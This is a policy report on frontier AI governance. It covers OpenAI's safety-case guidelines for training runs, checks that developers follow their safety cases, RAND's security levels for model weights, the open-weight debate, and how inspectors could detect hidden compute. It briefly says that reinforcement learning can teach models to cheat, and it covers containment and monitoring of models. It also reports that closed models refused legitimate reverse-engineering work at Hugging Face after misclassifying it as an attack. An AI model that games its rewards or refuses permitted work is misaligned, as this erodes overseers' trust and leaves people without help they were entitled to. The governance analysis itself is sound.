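OpenAI's September guidelines state that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the training stage in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results, which can also teach it to cheat. The guidelines do not cover later use of the model, inside or outside the company.

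The documentation must cover the model's training, containment and live monitoring. Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and keep unalterable records of the model's actions. If staff do not respond to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes how a training run is approved. A colleague first writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, it should publish what its investigation found.

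In November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It acknowledges that this slows releases.

thezvi thinks full implementation would put the industry miles ahead of its current practice, but doubts that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is that the guidelines list known dangers, so they could miss one that nobody has thought of. Another is that they do not treat a model's attempt at misbehaviour as an incident if the attempt fails. The holders of the veto also all work for the company that wants the model. Survey respondents scored the risk that conflicts of interest influence thresholds at 1.54, the second-highest agreement on any statement.

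David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company, made a similar criticism in an October essay, arguing that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough". According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blames a culture of rushing from launch to launch and wants laboratories to have overlapping protections like those of nuclear plants and busy airports. He thinks new laws alone would not be enough. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, a scheme that only collects documents would miss the problem, and the safety culture audits in the conditional treaty by Scholefield and colleagues would matter more.

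OpenAI has since proposed a more graduated scheme. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted digest of a company post, reports that OpenAI calls for shared limits on how far systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each successive threshold before going on. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal leaves open where the threshold lies and how a developer passes, which a regulator would most need to know.

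### Checking that a developer follows its safety case

A developer may have reasons to depart from its safety case after an authority approves it. Scher and Thiergart point out that the precautions can be technically difficult or expensive, and that the case limits what the developer may do with the model. For example, a company whose safety case covers only internal AI research could not use the model to run a pharmaceutical business, even if that would be very profitable.

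The paper's appendix sketches how an international body could check a developer's claims. The developer submits its plan for training, testing and controlling the model, and the body approves or rejects it. Inspectors then repeat parts of the training on computers that both sides trust. If the results match its records, the developer probably trained the model as it said. Inspectors can also repeat the safety tests or run them in a trusted execution environment. Tamper-proof logs would help show that the experiments cited in the safety case took place.

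Controls on a model in use need continuing checks. Run A's safety case depends on its filter, so the inspectors would have to know that every copy of the model runs behind that filter. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in a few secure data centres and monitoring the centres closely. This would not work for a model whose weights are public.

The body would also have to make sure that nobody is developing a frontier model without a safety case. If such models still need a lot of compute, it can monitor the chips. Otherwise it would depend on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services, and Scher and Thiergart are unsure how well those would work. They also mention tracking the relevant researchers, which raises privacy and sovereignty problems.

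Most of these tools were immature when Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024. They call computers that rival governments both trust "a tall order". If an agreement came soon, inspectors would have to read the developer's code directly, as in MIRI's draft agreement. With the right technology, Scher and Thiergart expect that the approach would probably show that a developer follows its safety case, though it would not show that the safety case is good. They thought international approval of safety cases might be ideal, but chose compute limits as their main example because AI safety was too poorly understood. Scher later made the same choice in MIRI's draft.

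## How well must model weights be protected at each level?

A developer can follow its safety case perfectly and still have its model stolen. A thief who copies Run A's weights is not bound by the licence, and no regulator can take the model back. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, running a stolen model takes only some computing power and knowledge of its architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than $5 for 750,000 words, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Before the report was published, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked.

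### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should usually stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
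|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks sprayed at random targets | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
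| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because frontier models are large. One terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to copy at a gigabit per second, but about two and a half years at 100 kilobits per second. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a defence that also aims to slow covert theft, from minutes or hours to days or years.

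The slower speed still allows about 2,000 words of text a second, enough for about 70 people receiving 30 words a second each, which might suit a research team. A website with 7,000 simultaneous users would need a limit 100 times higher, and a thief who hid the weights in that traffic could take them all in nine days. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits are worthwhile.

The experts RAND consulted agreed on most of the measures for SL1 and SL2, but much less on those for the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an operation that a state made a top priority. RAND also warns that its lists of measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A regulator could therefore require SL2 with some confidence about what it involves, but would have to make many contested choices to define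 SL5.

A system that meets its security level can still fail if attackers keep trying. Suppose a company's defences stop 95 per cent of standard state operations. If ten such operations target the company independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

AI may also narrow the gap in hacking ability between criminals and states. RAND expects SL4 attackers to have large stocks of software flaws that nobody else has discovered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit such flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A criminal group with a similar model might get past defences designed to stop criminals, so a rule that specifies which attackers a developer must be able to stop should stay effective longer than a fixed list of security measures.

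### Where the leading developers stand

In 2024, Belfield wrote that no company met SL3. *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, gives a slightly higher estimate, with most frontier developers finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and perhaps a few starting on SL4. The speaker notes that companies do not publish their security levels, so the estimate is informed guesswork.

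Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its previous standard guarded against opportunistic theft, while ASL-3 is meant to protect against sophisticated attackers other than states. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, quotes Anthropic's list of attackers, which includes organised criminals, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. ASL-3 is close to RAND's SL3, although the two scales are separate. The assessment scored Anthropic at only 10 per cent for setting measurable containment targets, so it is hard for outsiders to test whether ASL-3 protects against these attackers.

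Anthropic has since revised its voluntary safety policy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version recommends that the whole industry meet SL4 and guard against insiders, up to and including the chief executive. This recommendation doesn't mean that any company has reached SL4.

OpenAI tightened its security while developing Astra with isolated testing environments, restricted network access, and better protection and encryption of the weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). These measures are sensible, but a regulator cannot tell from the list alone which attackers they would stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safeguards for dangerous capabilities.

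RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, of how companies could reach it. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They aim to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for a company to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They think a developer close to automating AI research would need this protection. OpenAI's target for automating AI research is March 2028, so a model that needs SL5 could easily exist before SL5 is ready.

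### The schemes require security but rarely name a level

| Scheme | Security duty | Where it starts | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Approved safety and security plan before training, cybersecurity before release | RT-3 | None named |
| Belfield's national rules | Report on how the company protects training and weights, with stricter rules later | 10^26 FLOP | None fixed |
| Conditional treaty | Audit of the developer's information security | Threshold set by the AI safety institutes | None named |

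*Keep the Future Human* lists cybersecurity among the specifications for releasing an RT-3 system but doesn't say how much is enough. Its tiers include no security duty at RT-0 to RT-2. Belfield mentions RAND's security levels as an example of how the rules could become stricter but doesn't pick one, so his international agency would presumably have to choose. The security auditors in the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would also need a standard to audit against.

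Failing to set a required security level is a bigger problem for an international scheme than for a national one, because one country's authority could accept SL2 for a model that another country would allow only at SL4. Thieves would then target the country with the weaker rule, and everyone would be exposed to the stolen model.

Governments may find it hard to agree on a level, because at SL4 and SL5 the likely thief is another government. The United States and China might each prefer the other's companies to stay easy to break into. Belfield expects that at the highest levels companies will need help from their own country's intelligence agencies, which an international body could hardly provide. RAND says its analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief. A company is much harder to protect if its own government is willing to hack it or send in officers.

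Anthropic's framework includes a duty to report incidents, including theft of model weights and malicious changes to them. Reporting helps officials respond, but in a theft, the thief already has the model by the time they receive the report.

### Protection during training

A developer normally saves copies of a model throughout training, so a thief could steal one before training ends. Run A takes 69 days. A copy saved on day 60 would have received 87 per cent of the planned computation and would probably have most of the finished model's abilities. RAND therefore treats training as one of five settings that need protection, along with research, internal use, public access over the internet, and use on a customer's own machines.

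Belfield is the most explicit about this stage. He would require companies to tell the government how they protect the weights and the integrity of the training process, but his rules would not cover Run A, which is too small. Under Aguirre's tiers, the authority can insist on protection from the first day of an RT-3 run, but not if the developer expected an RT-2 system. The conditional treaty does not specify when the security audit takes place.

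OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its "Critical" level, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI put Astra at that level on 1 September 2026, after evaluating the model. The company had already tightened security as a precaution, but a rule triggered by the formal finding would have taken effect too late. A compute threshold can apply from the first day, but it also requires protection for some models that turn out to be harmless.

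High security also limits how developers can train models. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the most sensitive systems sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. If staff need to move more data than an enclave's connection allows, they must carry it on encrypted storage devices. Training one model across several sites may then be impossible, or may require methods that exchange data far less often, perhaps once a day.

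SL5 is harder still to combine with public release. RAND did not think off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. The draft covers training and internal use on a network with no outside connections. Regulators who required SL5 for Run A's website today would in effect ban the site.

### Can a developer publish its weights?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without stealing them, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies. Open release is therefore incompatible with a serious duty to protect weights. It also conflicts with Aguirre's demand for a kill switch that nobody can remove, since people who run their own copy of a model can change the software around it.

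CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this because Claude runs on systems it oversees. A developer loses that control over copies of a model that others run on their own systems. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says the safeguards on an open model are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them.

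More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, defended open weights in a July 2026 letter. They acknowledged risks but argued against a ban. Open models are usually cheaper, and customers can adapt them, which gives small firms an alternative to the largest developers. Outside researchers can look for weaknesses without asking the developer's permission. The companies also argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

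The break-in at Hugging Face is good evidence for keeping capable open models available to security teams. When the company investigated, advanced closed models refused to help with reverse engineering because they misclassified the work as an attack, so it used open models instead. However, developers of closed models could also give verified investigators a less restricted version. The case for open models is weaker for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than fixing software.

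A tiered scheme can partly accommodate both sides by allowing open release in the lower tiers, where most academic models belong, and forbidding it where a stolen copy would be dangerous. The dispute would then be over where to draw that line. Above it, supervised access to closed models could preserve some of the research benefit, but researchers would again need the developer's permission.

### How far behind are open models?

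Requiring developers to secure a closed model's weights keeps its capabilities from criminals only until an equally capable open-weight model is released. If that takes six months, even perfect security delays criminals' access by only six months, unless the licensing scheme also restricts the open-weight model.

Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, suggests that the gap was small in mid-2026. Moonshot says K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* also places K3 behind the American frontier. Moonshot's comparison is weak evidence because it is the company's own and covers selected tasks, and it can't be converted into a lag in months. OpenAI has also begun releasing Astra since K3 appeared.

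A developer can close part of the gap without stealing weights by using distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a better one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to American agencies, six firms based in China did this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Securing the weights would not prevent distillation, but a provider can limit how many answers each account receives. Transformer notes that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation and how much from the company's own work.

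*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that know-how can leak too, since an employee can pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation. It proposes five levels of protection for such knowledge, and the top two may require isolated offices and restrictions on travel and remote work.

A shortage of chips, however, can slow developers who are trying to catch up. In leaked comments to investors, DeepSeek's chief executive said he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. If that is right, chip controls may do more to preserve the gap than weight security does. They would not help if a developer with plenty of chips chose to publish its weights.

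### What Run A's developer could afford

RAND says cost and effort rise significantly with each level. Run A's company spends $200 million a year on research. A tenth of that would pay for 50 security specialists at $400,000 each, with nothing left for equipment.

The company could probably meet SL2. Commercial cloud services provide much of SL1, and SL2 consists mainly of good industry practice applied everywhere. SL3 would be difficult, because the company would need an elite outside team to attack its systems, staff with experience of state-backed hackers, and checks on all suppliers, even those for air conditioning. It probably couldn't meet SL4, which may require changes to the data centre itself, because a company that rents its chips would need the owner's cooperation. SL5 would require defending against an opponent whose budget could be five times the company's yearly research spending.

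Yet Run A is an RT-3 system, in the most dangerous tier that Aguirre permits. If the authority interpreted the cybersecurity requirement as SL4, the company could not train its model, however good its safety case. A reason for such a rule is that a stolen model is equally dangerous whether its developer was rich or poor, but the rule would leave frontier AI to a handful of very large companies.

Belfield also proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which could concentrate frontier training at sites with extensive security. A smaller developer might use such a site instead of building its own, but keeping several companies' weights in one place would make the site a more attractive target.

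Protecting weights can also slow development. Several of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, and at SL4 the security team must be able to put protection ahead of other staff's priorities. A company that adopted these measures alone could fall behind its competitors. Anthropic acknowledges that some safeguards are difficult for one company to achieve by itself. An international rule that required SL4 of every RT-3 developer would slow them all, so none would fall behind the others for protecting its weights.

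## How small a facility can inspectors reach?

Safety cases, weight security and the other duties bind only facilities that an authority knows about. Inspectors have to check that declared chips are being used as their owner says, and someone has to look for undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems, because a country could pass every inspection at its declared sites while training a banned model somewhere else.

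### What inspectors do at a declared site

In the simplest inspection that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors check the chips in the building against the owner's list and install cameras so that no chip can leave unnoticed. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technical obstacle to regular inspections or continuous monitoring of data centres.

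Scher and Thiergart add "compute accounting" because a count does not show what the chips are computing. The owner keeps a record of every job, and inspectors check whether the records are true. The owner must also show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned training run.

The share of a facility's chip time that inspectors must account for depends on the compute threshold. In a year, 10,000 H100-equivalents provide 87.6 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 50 per cent utilisation. To rule out a hidden training run of 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's ban begins, inspectors would have to account for about 99.4 per cent of those chip-hours. A cap of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to check, because the whole site could not reach it in a year.

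Inspectors can test the records by re-running part of a job, as they would to check a safety case. As Ansari describes it, the developer regularly saves the model's weights during training and notes which data it used, so that inspectors can later repeat any segment. The developer doesn't know which segments they will choose, so a modest number of checks is likely to expose false records. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026).

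Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested a replay method on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters and found that it added little work for the developer. They designed the method to check scientific claims, and frontier models are far larger than the ones they tested. Replaying the declared work confirms only that it took place, and the chips might also have done other work.

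### What power and network readings add

A power meter can detect AI training because the chips pause computing about once a second to exchange results, which makes their power use rise and fall in a regular pattern. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's main supply. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

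They also tested eight disguises, and the only effective one was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the meter still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also meant the operator needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to get an equally good model. The results are encouraging, but the power data came from a model of a data centre rather than a real one, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

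*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) provides some evidence from real hardware. A sensor clamped to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 recorded the current during permitted work, and a monitor then flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

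The reference recording is the weak point, because an operator who secretly trains a model during the recording teaches the monitor to accept training as normal. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 clean ones completely hid one disguised run, and the monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to control the machine while they make the recording.

Power readings are less useful for measuring how much computation was done. An operator can do the declared work with less energy than inspectors expect and use the difference for undeclared work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this on Nvidia A100 chips and found a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41 per cent of the machine's capacity. Re-running the declared work, along with other restrictions on the operator, reduced the amount that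 inspectors could not rule out to 5.9 per cent. At a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, that share of capacity could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days. Inspectors would therefore need other methods besides power metering to enforce MIRI's ban, even at a site they visit every day.

Inspectors could also limit the bandwidth between chips, as MIRI's draft allows. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. One group of 128 H100s would take about six months to reach 10^24 FLOP. This method doesn't require access to the developer's code, and they think it would require only minor changes to existing technology.

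### Challenge inspections of undeclared sites

Inspectors have no list of chips to check at an undeclared site. They first need a reason to suspect that the building contains AI chips, which might come from a satellite image, an unusual electricity bill or a tip from an employee. They then have to establish whether the chips are there, and the owner may have time to move them before anyone arrives.

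The host government also has to let the inspectors in. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, countries can use their own satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals to look for violations, but the Executive Council must approve challenge inspections. The United States and China each have a veto on the Council, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

The other side could still learn something from a refusal. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a country's refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, as nuclear inspectors do. But a government might also refuse because the building contains a military secret unrelated to AI, so a refusal would be hard to interpret. A rival could also demand inspections simply to see inside.

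### Why detection gets difficult below 10,000 chips

The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared cover hidden sites the least. Their tables list 15 kinds of measure for keeping declared sites within the rules, 11 for controlling new chips and only 8 for finding hidden sites. The Pause Button and Aguirre's proposal include none of those 8. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the most serious gap, because an authority that cannot find hidden sites monitors only the chips that countries choose to show it.

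According to one analysis, inspectors could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. Below that size, data centres quickly become hard to distinguish from other buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
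| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43 per cent of American commercial buildings |

Cooling equipment is the best clue to a small facility. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling equipment that normally serves a far bigger building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of those at or below that size. An array of towers beside a small building therefore stands out in a satellite image.

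A test of automatic detection supports the same conclusion. Joshua Clymer's software for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. But four sites are very few, and the largest drew 3.2 MW, so the test shows almost nothing about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, which would hold roughly 3,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents.

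Electricity records are less distinctive, because aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An inspectorate that made 500 visits a year could see every site above 10 MW within three years, but might need 60 years to see every site above 0.1 MW. It would also have to distinguish the smaller sites from millions of ordinary businesses that use similar amounts of electricity. A site that generates its own power would not appear in the utility's records.

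Sales records and company documents can reveal who bought the chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in its count (about 78 per cent) to an owner. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI had located the facilities for far fewer of the chips, just 15 per cent, though it looked only for large sites.

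Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Satellites would miss an underground site. Nearby sensors might detect vibrations from its cooling system, but someone would have to suspect the location first, and the operator could dampen the vibrations.

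The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because it rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics cards and the legal, commercial and political obstacles that could stop inspectors long before technical limits do.

### What could an undetected site train?

How few chips inspectors must be able to find depends on how much training an agreement prohibits. The times below assume 50 per cent utilisation.

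| H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 40 years | 4,000 years |
| 100 | 231 days | 6.3 years | 634 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 231 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 231 days |

Inspectors can therefore enforce the cap of 10^27 FLOP that Aguirre and ControlAI propose by detecting data centres, provided nobody hides a very large site. A data centre just small enough to escape detection would need more than six years to exceed the cap. *A Narrow Path* also caps computing speed at 10^19 FLOP/s, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, so even the smallest site that exceeds this limit should be just large enough to detect.

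Belfield's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is borderline. A site at the limit of detection would take 231 days to reach it, which is slow but possible. Inspectors cannot enforce ControlAI's training licence or the Pause Button's cap, both at 10^25 FLOP, by detecting sites, because the same site would need only 23 days. Run A's 10,000 chips are at the limit, but its developer could stay below it by using half as many and finish in about four and a half months. MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP is even harder to enforce this way, since 1,000 chips could exceed it in 23 days. So is ControlAI's compute licence, which starts at 100 H100-equivalents, few enough to fit in a container.

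Even the highest caps may not stay enforceable for long. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the agency lowers a cap of 10^27 FLOP to match, the cap will fall to about 1.1 × 10^26 after two years. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents could then exceed it in less than nine months. Several small sites could also share one training run. Scher and Thiergart expect anyone who breaks an agreement to try this, and warn that even sites with about 5,000 chips may need monitoring.

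The lower tiers therefore depend on honest declarations and control of the chip supply. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than rely on finding secret data centres. Like Belfield's chip agreement, this approach relies on the chip supply chain having very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note, for example, that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC dominates the advanced packaging for AI chips. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a declared site, it matters much less how small a hidden site can be. If tracking fails, governments can halt production.

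This does not cover chips that buyers already have. A million unaccounted-for chips would fill 1,000 sites of 1,000 chips each, and if the chips matched H100s, every site could exceed the threshold for MIRI's ban within a month. Inspectors would have to find these chips when the agreement begins, through sales records, declarations and informants. Enforcing MIRI's 16-chip limit would depend most heavily on such evidence, because a cluster of that size looks like ordinary office equipment from outside.

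### Inspectors may also learn secrets

Governments and companies have resisted inspections before. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspections hindered arms control during the Cold War. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. An AI data centre can raise both concerns because it may hold a company's most valuable model and also do military work.

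The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff". Even basic facts, such as the location and number of a country's chips, could reveal something of strategic value. An article in War on the Rocks argues that better analysis of sensor readings catches more violations but also exposes more secrets. If the parties limit the readings to protect those secrets, some doubt remains, and opponents at home can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

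The worry about sensors is reasonable. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out a model's design from the magnetic signals of the chip running it. A slow meter on a building's main supply would presumably reveal less than a probe next to each chip, but it would also give inspectors less information.

Several proposals try to limit what inspectors see. Belfield would inspect only the largest clusters and might restrict inspectors to randomly chosen chips or racks. The inspectors would check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring and would not need to look at the models.

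Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes "hashes" of all the data that passes through. These are short digital fingerprints that do not reveal the contents, and they are all the inspectors receive. Inspectors can later pick some hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a protected facility, which checks the data without showing it to the inspectors. The operator can watch the line that carries the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaking out. The device is meant to make it infeasible to send the results of a secret training run out over the cables. It would not stop the run itself, and guards would still have to keep anyone from carrying the results out on a disk.

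Inspectors could also re-run jobs in a data centre that the rival countries build and guard together, if both sides could trust the equipment.

### Which methods exist

| Method | What inspectors learn | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Number and location of chips | Ready to use |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Whatever employees disclose | Ready to use, with uncertain results |
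| Power meter on the main supply | Whether training is probably under way | Simulations only |
| Current sensor on each chip | Whether the work matches the declaration | Laboratory test on one chip |
| Network device that sends only hashes | Fingerprints of incoming and outgoing data | Design without a demonstration device |
| Re-running jobs in a jointly trusted data centre | Whether the records are true | Replay tests on small models; still needs a trusted site |
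| Security features inside chips | Which code and model the chip ran | Commercial versions, not yet secure enough against states |

The methods that are ready either require foreign inspectors on site or depend on employees to report violations. The methods that would protect secrets best are still being researched. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari thinks the gap between commercial chip security and what a treaty would need is large but shrinking.

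Estimates of how long verification will take to develop vary widely. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that inspectors could verify rules for data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. That would require new monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. Among the experts the UN Scientific Advisory Board cites on verification hardware, optimists expect production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible.

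Until the technology is ready, countries that sign an agreement would have to give inspectors physical access, the most intrusive kind of inspection, as MIRI's draft requires. The burden would be heaviest under a low threshold like MIRI's, because inspectors would need access to thousands of small sites and would have to account for nearly every chip-hour at the large ones.

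## Where should the exemption for academics and small developers end?

Exempting small developers makes a scheme much easier to enforce, because inspectors can ignore the small sites that are hardest to find. But no authority sees what an exempt developer is training. Proposals and laws use different criteria for exemption, and whether Run A's company or the university group in Run B is exempt depends on which criterion applies.

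| Basis of the exemption | Example | Run A (3 × 10^25 FLOP, expert-level, small company) | Run B (10^23 FLOP, university group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little compute | ControlAI's training licence, from 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Exempt |
| Weak capability | Aguirre's safe harbour for weak systems | Covered | Exempt |
| Narrow purpose | MIRI's exceptions for self-driving vehicles and medical technology | Covered | Covered |
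| Company size | Anthropic's tests of revenue and research spending | Exempt | Exempt |
| Research status | The EU's exemption for models developed solely for research | Covered | Exempt |

An exemption based on compute is the easiest to apply, because a developer can calculate from its chips and schedule whether a run will pass 10^25 FLOP. An exemption for weak systems matches the danger more closely. But nobody knows a model's abilities before training, so a research group could lose its exemption because its model turned out more capable than expected.

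Exempting narrow systems protects useful products, but some narrow systems are dangerous. Heim and Koessler point out that specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict protein structure, generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so an exemption based on compute would exempt them too. The 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold for biology models. Heim and Koessler are unsure that this works, because data quality matters much more for these tools and the link between compute and ability is less well established.

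Company size is a poor guide to danger, as Run A shows. An exemption based on research status covers academics however large their training runs become, but a research model is as easy to misuse as a commercial one once its weights are public.

### Aguirre's safe harbours

The safe harbours in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* protect a developer from strict liability. They are a lighter kind of exemption, because they affect only who pays for harm. The strict liability he proposes is joint and several, which means a victim can claim the full damages from any one of the parties responsible. A developer in a safe harbour is subject to the ordinary rules instead, and in the United States those require the victim to prove fault.

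To claim that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably safe, the developer prepares a safety case, and an agency or an accredited auditor approves it. "Weak" means roughly below expert level at the tasks the system is meant for. To use the safe harbour for low compute, the developer only has to supply credible estimates of the system's total training compute and highest running speed.

For the university group, that could be a single page of arithmetic. The group would qualify under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the highest that Aguirre's rules allow, even if his counting rule for distilled models added a larger model's 2 × 10^25 FLOP to its total.

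Liability has less effect on small developers. A company with $50 million in yearly revenue could not pay for a $1 billion disaster, whatever the rule on fault, so exempting such companies from strict liability gives up little. Some small developers will never have heard of the safe harbours. Aguirre wants companies, non-profits and government agencies to develop standards for how courts should treat a developer that did not claim one in advance.

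### Rules that apply at any size

A developer that needs no licence may still have to obey other rules. ControlAI applies its four prohibitions even to models below its thresholds, so a doctoral student who used one small model to design a better one could break the ban on AI that improves AI. MIRI's bans on research methods also apply at any scale, and developers covered by Aguirre's safe harbours must still meet the duties of his tiers.

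Such rules make sense if a discovery on a few chips could make every large cluster more dangerous. But they take away much of the benefit of an exemption, which is that small developers don't have to study the law. A student can use a calculator to check whether their work is under a limit of 10^22 FLOP, but might need a lawyer to find out whether an experiment counts as improving AI.

### What a run costs, and how many models each threshold covers

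| Training compute | Cost of the chips | Known models above this size |
|---|---|---|
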